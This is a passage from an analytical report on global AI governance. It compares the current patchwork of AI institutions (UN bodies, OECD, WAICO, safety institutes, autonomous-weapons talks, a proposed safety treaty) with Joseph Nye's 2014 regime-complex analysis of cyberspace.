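AI shares the problem that Klein and Patrick blame in cyberspace, rivalry between powerful states. They describe a "pell-mell race" between the United States and China to dominate the technology. To temper the rivalry, they propose including more countries on some issues, and they praise Britain for inviting China to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. To reduce incoherence between institutions, they propose negotiating shared principles from the outset. Cyber diplomats tried both approaches, agreeing on UN norms in 2015 and later holding talks open to every UN member. States kept breaching the norms while the talks continued. This suggests that Klein and Patrick's remedies could help AI institutions survive without doing much to restrain their member states.

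Their regime complex would have four functions. They expected the quickest progress on building scientific understanding, but warned that the UN climate panel, the usual model, takes six or seven years to complete each assessment. Setting standards and harmonising regulations would take longer. Aviation and shipping have global agencies for this, but each agency covers one industry, whereas AI affects all industries. Sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries would be contentious, partly because of companies' intellectual property. Collective security would be hardest, so they suggested starting with codes of conduct, voluntary export controls and confidence-building measures such as hotlines.

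### Climate and the internet as models

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, called the existing arrangements a "weak" regime complex. Some institutions were linked (the G7, for example, had drawn on the OECD's work for its principles on advanced AI), but most worked in isolation. Isolation does little harm when bodies cover very different subjects, such as autonomous weapons and risk management standards for businesses, but it does more when several bodies write competing principles for the same thing.

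Formal agreement was also producing little action. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice.

Roberts and colleagues thought new institutions would face obstacles because states mistrust each other and see AI as a source of advantage, and because the international system is already crowded with organisations that adapt slowly. They preferred to strengthen the links between existing bodies by aligning their targets, sharing information, forming partnerships and agreeing on ways to settle conflicts. An expert body would supply common goals. The OECD could fill that role for a while, ideally with a mandate from the G20, which has a broader membership and has already delegated international tax work to the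 OECD.

Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their precedent. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce a global bargain, attention turned to action by local governments and companies as well as states, with the UN climate panel's assessments as a common reference. Roberts and colleagues admit that AI involves more disagreement over values and more competition between states than climate does, and that governments and companies have broken climate pledges. But they cite research finding that the boldest pledges have been the most credible. Credible pledges don't guarantee lower emissions, so the precedent shows that a scattered system can keep going and grow after central bargaining fails, but not that it solves the problem.

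They do not cite Nye, but they draw on part of the history he covered. Citing a study of the Budapest Convention, they warn that states outside the Council of Europe might reject its AI convention, then in draft, because those states had no part in writing it. The warning fits Russia, but not the dozens of countries that have joined the Budapest Convention since Nye wrote.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) present the internet more favourably in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They propose a "network of networks", though they neither cite Nye nor use the term "regime complex". Data can travel across the internet by many routes, so the failure of one cable or hub rarely stops it. They argue that governance spread over many bodies would have the same resilience, and that duplicated efforts would act as natural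 experiments.

Their best example began in the G7, where Japan proposed a study of AI in 2016. The OECD took up the work, and its 2019 principles then influenced the G20. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A supporting group grew to include 49 governments outside the G7, and the OECD developed a way for companies to report on how they apply the code. Nye had hoped for this kind of spread from a small group. But the code is voluntary, and supporting it requires very little of a government.

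The engineering comparison also overlooks the internet's shared protocols, which let data take another route. AI regulators have no common protocol, so a second set of rules may contradict the first instead of backing it up. Kerry and colleagues attribute the resilience to the dispersal around the core regime, but in Nye's terms it comes from the core itself.

Kerry and colleagues are more careful about ICANN. Kerry took part in its separation from the US government, first as an official and later as a lawyer at a firm that advised on the new arrangements. They take ICANN as proof that companies, engineers and other groups can govern something international for a long time, but note that AI raises far more public policy questions than domain names do and will need more government involvement. They also concede that the internet spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security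 and privacy afterwards.

### A looser meaning

None of these works took its definition of a regime complex from Nye, and the meaning of the term widened as it moved between fields.

| Work | What "regime complex" means | Use of Nye's cyber paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nye (2014) | A loosely coupled set of regimes, between a single legal instrument and full fragmentation | |
| Cihon and colleagues (2020) | Three or more regimes on one issue, with overlapping members and potentially problematic interactions | An example of diffuse governance |
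| Tallberg and colleagues (2023) | Diverse, partly overlapping arrangements with no clear central institution or hierarchy | None |
| Klein and Patrick (2024) | A "collage" of overlapping multilateral arrangements that facilitate cooperation | A cautionary tale |
| Roberts and colleagues (2024) | Many centres of governance with some links between them (no formal definition) | None |
| Kerry and colleagues (2025) | Term not used | None |

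Nye's definition requires links between regimes, so it excludes a set of unconnected institutions. Cihon and colleagues similarly required the regimes to interact, and they used a separate term, "fragmentation", for a "patchwork" of institutions with different members and rules. But even they wrote of a "centralised regime complex", whereas Raustiala and Victor considered the absence of hierarchy essential to the concept.

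The change is clearer in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda by Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023). They observe that AI governance has many parts and no hierarchy, and conclude that "regime complex" describes it best. The lack of a hierarchy shows that AI governance is not fully integrated, but not that its parts are connected. They mention the internet as another decentralised field, but there they cite Raustiala and Victor's article on plant genes.

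Earlier research on regime complexes found that existing rules shape new ones, that states seek out the forums that favour them and that rules contradict each other. Tallberg and colleagues treat these as possibilities to investigate in AI governance. To explain how the system develops, they propose studying power, interests and ideas, much the same three approaches that Nye compared in 2014. They also ask whether the people affected by the rules have any say in them, which Nye's measures do not cover.

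*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) uses the word "patchwork" to describe what regime complex theory predicts about AI, citing Cihon, Maas and Kemp, who had earlier used the word to define fragmentation. The paper accepts the theory for commercial AI but argues that it does not apply to military and strategic AI, because rival powers share neither norms nor means of verification in those areas. Nye, by contrast, included war and espionage in his cyber regime complex even though he rated compliance low on both.

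Keohane and Victor, and later Nye, claimed flexibility and adaptability for institutions that were loosely linked. Writers who apply the term more broadly, to any collection of institutions, cannot claim those advantages without first showing that the links exist. Among the scholars discussed here, only Roberts and colleagues really check for links, and they find few.

### Nye's own view of AI

In July 2024, Nye drew on nuclear history in a column about AI, *Artificial intelligence and national security* (Oman Observer), but did not mention regime complexes. The column reported on a meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, a group of former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists. Nye worried about autonomous weapons and about terrorists using AI to develop a contagious virus. Because some weapons have to react faster than a person can, he thought humans should set tight limits in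 the code on what such weapons may do. He mainly concluded from the meeting that governments needed to move faster.

Nye cited as precedents the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's inspections, and a 1978 agreement among the leading nuclear countries to restrain exports of their most sensitive technology. He wrote that this history "suggests some paths for AI", acknowledged obvious differences, and did not say which path he preferred. The column is about war and terrorism, where states have most of the control, so it does not show that he had given up on the regime complex. It also does not support the claim that he advocated one for AI.

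That same spring, two of the works above argued against the nuclear model. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the 1968 treaty, and that governments had agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons but do not agree on the danger of AI. They also argued that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to nuclear material. Klein and Patrick largely agreed, except about the most advanced chips. By their figures, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and produce over 90% of specialised AI chips.

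These objections therefore weaken Nye's third precedent, restraint in exports, less than they weaken the idea of an inspectorate. But the 1978 agreement held among the leading nuclear countries despite the Cold War, whereas the US chip controls, in force since October 2022, are aimed at China. Klein and Patrick recognize the difficulty of depriving China of the technology while giving it a reason to cooperate, as Western governments would have to do.

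## Whether AI governance fits the comparison in 2026

### The structure of the field

In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith maps international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 on four dimensions of a regime complex: scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. Roughly, these are how many institutions it has, how much they differ in kind, how closely they overlap and whether any outranks the others.

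Geith's larger study with Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, summarise its findings: the field has no hierarchy, most of it is in Europe, and its institutions differ little in function. The last finding weakens Klein and Patrick's case for a regime complex, which they recommended because different bodies could divide the work, since that division had barely begun by 2024.

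Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while at least a hundred countries belonged to none.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with wider membership, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Neither body can bind anyone, but the panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, and the chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, must seek "common understandings" among governments on what to prioritise. The chairs of the first Dialogue reported that governments still disagreed about the scope,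 priorities and institutional form of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The week after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November WAICO had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to approve the agreement and that the organisation was still preparing to operate.

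Shortly before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared the planned WAICO with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements. They found that no existing organisation combined membership open to every state, whatever its political values, with an agenda centred on development. They expected WAICO's members to come mainly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and the signatories named so far fit that. But most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they coded WAICO from official Chinese statements, so their findings reflect China's stated intentions for the organisation.

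WAICO could become a case of contested multilateralism, like Russia's campaign for a UN cybercrime treaty, but it isn't one yet because it has no rules that compete with anyone else's. Guey and colleagues think it will more likely serve as a place for developing countries to agree on a position before going to the UN. The UN secretary-general attended the signing.

### Whether the institutions are linked

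Nye's definition requires regimes, each with some order among its rules, and links between the regimes. AI governance has a few such links. The UN panel reports to the Dialogue, and the OECD's principles influenced the G20's. Some countries also belong to both camps. Georgia, for example, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in 2026.

Many other efforts proceed separately. In *AI will affect everyone's future. Its governance can't belong to a few*, published by Tech Policy Press, a co-leader of one of the Geneva sessions wrote that several projects to assess AI safety research, including one funded by Britain and one from Singapore, had been "largely moving in isolation".

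Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion after analysing 327 policy documents from the G20 and regional bodies in Africa and Asia. They found that regions pursue similar aims with different tools, and argued that governance can work without identical rules. Similar aims make a later agreement easier. But similar rules are not necessarily linked, since a change in one may not affect the others.

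AI governance therefore barely meets Nye's requirement for links, and institutions use the links more to share information and draft language than to create obligations. It does worse on his requirement for regimes, because most of the institutions offer principles with no order of precedence among them. I would place it closer to the fragmented end of Nye's scale than cyber governance was in 2014.

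### Four AI issues on Nye's measures

The ratings below are this report's own. They use Nye's definitions and are as approximate as his.

| Issue | Depth | Breadth | Fabric | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Medium | Medium | Loose | Mixed |
| Safety testing of the most capable models | Low | Low | Loose | Mixed |
| Military uses | Medium | Low | Tight | Unclear |
| Human rights | Medium | Low | Mixed | Low |

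ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, have had a joint committee on AI since 2017, and both the United States and China take part. The committee's best-known standard, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems and does not specify how a model must behave. The European Union is developing standards to support its AI Act, and the United States has a voluntary framework for managing risk. Depth is medium because these standards and frameworks overlap and none takes precedence. Companies mostly adopt such standards when a customer or regulator asks them to.

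Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government institutes for AI safety testing in 2024, without China. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen cases and gave the network the lowest score for breadth. Its members have no common rule on which test results should stop a release. The fabric is loose because companies own the models and largely decide who may examine them. Chesterman reports that by mid-2026 the United States had arranged for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but the scheme was voluntary and its benchmarking classified. Leading companies do submit models for testing, but there are so few rules that this is weak evidence of compliance.

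Military AI falls under the laws of armed conflict, like any other means of warfare, so it gets the medium depth rating that Nye gave cyber war. Talks on specific rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, reached the UN's conventional weapons forum in 2014 and stalled over definitions. On 21 November 2026 governments in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules but did not decide whether they would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

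The Geneva decision doesn't raise the rating for breadth, because agreeing to write rules doesn't commit a state to accepting them. Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to make even non-binding commitments. Compliance is unclear because there are no specific rules to obey yet.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, but it exempts national defence and gives each party some choice over how to apply it to private companies. Support for a rights-based approach is patchy. EJIL: Talk! compared the statements governments made to the Geneva Dialogue and found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights, while Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not. Japan had signed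 the Council of Europe's convention the year before, so an omission from one speech is weak evidence of a single country's position. The Group of 77's omission is stronger evidence because its members negotiate a common text.

Compliance is low because governments that restrict speech use AI to do it. Freedom House found in 2023 that more than 20 countries required or encouraged online platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech.

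### No core that everyone needs

The biggest difference from Nye's table is that AI has no core regime. None of the four AI issues rates high on any dimension.

A network that doesn't follow internet standards loses its connection to other networks, but a company can train and sell a powerful AI model without following any international standard. Governments also lose little by ignoring the standards bodies.

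AI may still acquire a core of this kind. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, need common protocols to connect to databases, shops and each other. Anthropic released one such protocol in 2024, and its competitors OpenAI and Google adopted it. In 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation that several companies support. The internet's standards spread in much the same way.

But agent protocols would govern how agents connect and set few limits on what they do afterwards. A company could follow every agent protocol and still release a dangerous model, much as governments that obey the domain name rules can still censor. A core of such protocols could make AI governance more stable without making AI much safer.

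### One model, many issues

Loose coupling is harder to maintain when the same product is central to several issues. A general-purpose model can tutor a child, find weaknesses in a power company's software and help an army choose targets. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department clashed publicly because the company did not want its general-purpose model, Claude, used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Chesterman cites the dispute as a sign that the line between civilian and military AI governance may blur.

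AI's many uses may not rule out the comparison, because the internet is a general-purpose technology too. Spies, shops and armies use the same networks, yet Nye could distinguish seven issues because law usually regulates what people do with a technology. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between uses, covering AI in hiring and policing but excluding military use.

I find this convincing for rules on particular uses, but less so for rules on the models themselves. If China and the United States agreed to test each other's models for the ability to break into computer networks, each would learn about the other's capacity for espionage. An agreement on safety testing would therefore depend on trust in military matters, which is the kind of dependence loose coupling is supposed to avoid.

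### A few powerful companies

Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralisation, has since written a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He argues that AI's path depends on human choices. He wants institutions that can adapt to changes in the technology, in international law and in the regime complex itself. He offers ways to compare designs and does not propose a single blueprint.

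Chesterman's review praises the book's range but objects to how often it says what "we" should do. He found the word "we" more than 400 times. Governments and companies have different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them for a common purpose. A few firms control the computing power, cloud services and models that the most advanced AI depends on. They decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members made commitments about their own laws but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

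Nye's measure of fabric doesn't capture this concentration, because thousands of engineers seeking consensus and a handful of companies competing for a market would both be rated "loose". The engineers' openness helped make internet standards acceptable around the world. Competing companies have no similar process, and any one of them can change course without consulting anyone. An assessment of AI needs a fifth measure, the number of actors that could block or break a rule on their own.

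Concentration may also make governance easier, because a regulator has few companies to watch, most of them in a few countries. A government can also restrict access to what developers need, as the United States has done with advanced chips. But how a government uses this power changes with elections. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that also covered the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of some advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it but kept controls on chips.

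### Rival security systems

*High vs. Low AGI* claims that strategic AI lies outside any regime complex. Its examples include the military AI programmes of NATO and China, and American chip controls against China's drive for self-sufficiency. In each case, the paper argues, the two sides are pursuing incompatible goals rather than governing a shared problem.

But Nye's cyber regime complex included war and espionage, and rivals can still agree on shared rules. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to ban atmospheric nuclear tests, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons shows that today's rivals can at least agree to negotiate.

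This reply is more convincing for weapons than for espionage or the race to build more capable models. If an issue with no accepted rules can count as part of a regime complex, the concept excludes very little. Mapping such an issue may still be useful as a reminder that it is ungoverned, but doing so gives no reason to expect loose coupling to help with it.

### Time and the cost of failure

In his comparison of cyberspace with the nuclear age, Nye noted that states did not ratify the first arms control treaty until 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. If we count the same 18 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, states would ratify the first comparable AI treaty in 2040. The starting date is arbitrary, but any plausible choice implies a long wait for a technology changing this fast.

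States could wait to act on cybercrime because the damage was bearable. Even US$400 billion a year, the top of the range Nye cited, would be only about 0.5% of world GDP, which was about US$80 trillion. Nye mistakenly gave the share as 0.05%. His argument still holds, since governments can tolerate losses of half a percent, especially when they are spread over many victims who mostly recover.

A catastrophic AI failure might not allow recovery. The UN panel warned that it may be too late to act on a danger once the evidence for it is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or when used maliciously. Trial and error is one of the main attractions of a regime complex, but it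 is a poor method if the first serious error is irreversible.

Defenders of a regime complex can answer that small groups move faster than universal negotiations, and that smaller accidents may give warning. The UN panel produced its first report within a year of the General Assembly's decision to create it, far faster than the UN climate panel works. But quick scientific reports don't guarantee quick agreement between governments, which discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade before they agreed even to draft rules. Chesterman thinks major changes to international institutions usually require a crisis, though he notes that the treaty to protect the ozone layer came quickly.

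### A treaty as the core

The danger of an irreversible failure is the best argument for a binding treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and governance. A network of safety institutes could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable.

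Such a treaty would set a common limit, whereas under voluntary rules a company or country that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. The treaty could also be narrow, because few developers can afford the largest training runs. Chesterman, too, sees the absence of red lines on uncontrollable AI as the main gap in global governance.

The practical objections are serious. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so any threshold would need frequent revision. Inspections would risk exposing commercial and military secrets. Maas adds that red lines have worked better than bans on particular techniques, but that negotiators still have to define the harm they want to prevent. Political support was also weak when the UN discussed AI institutions in 2024. According to Chesterman, governments did not want an ambitious design and had little or no money for one.

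A regime complex could include a treaty of this kind. Nye thought a treaty limited to the core of the internet might make sense, and his account of nuclear history is a closer precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, but governments added looser arrangements, such as a group of countries that restrain sensitive exports and, from 2003, a partnership to intercept illicit shipments. Nye credits the treaty and these arrangements with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons to nine countries, when observers in the 1960s had expected 25. Disputes over human rights or copyright would not have to delay a separate AI treaty on catastrophic risk.

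The nuclear precedent also shows why an AI treaty would be harder to obtain. It would have to restrain developers who might gain by cheating, unlike a treaty on domain names, which would protect rules that nearly everyone already follows. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly barred countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. A treaty on catastrophic AI risk would have to limit the countries leading in AI, above all the United States and China.
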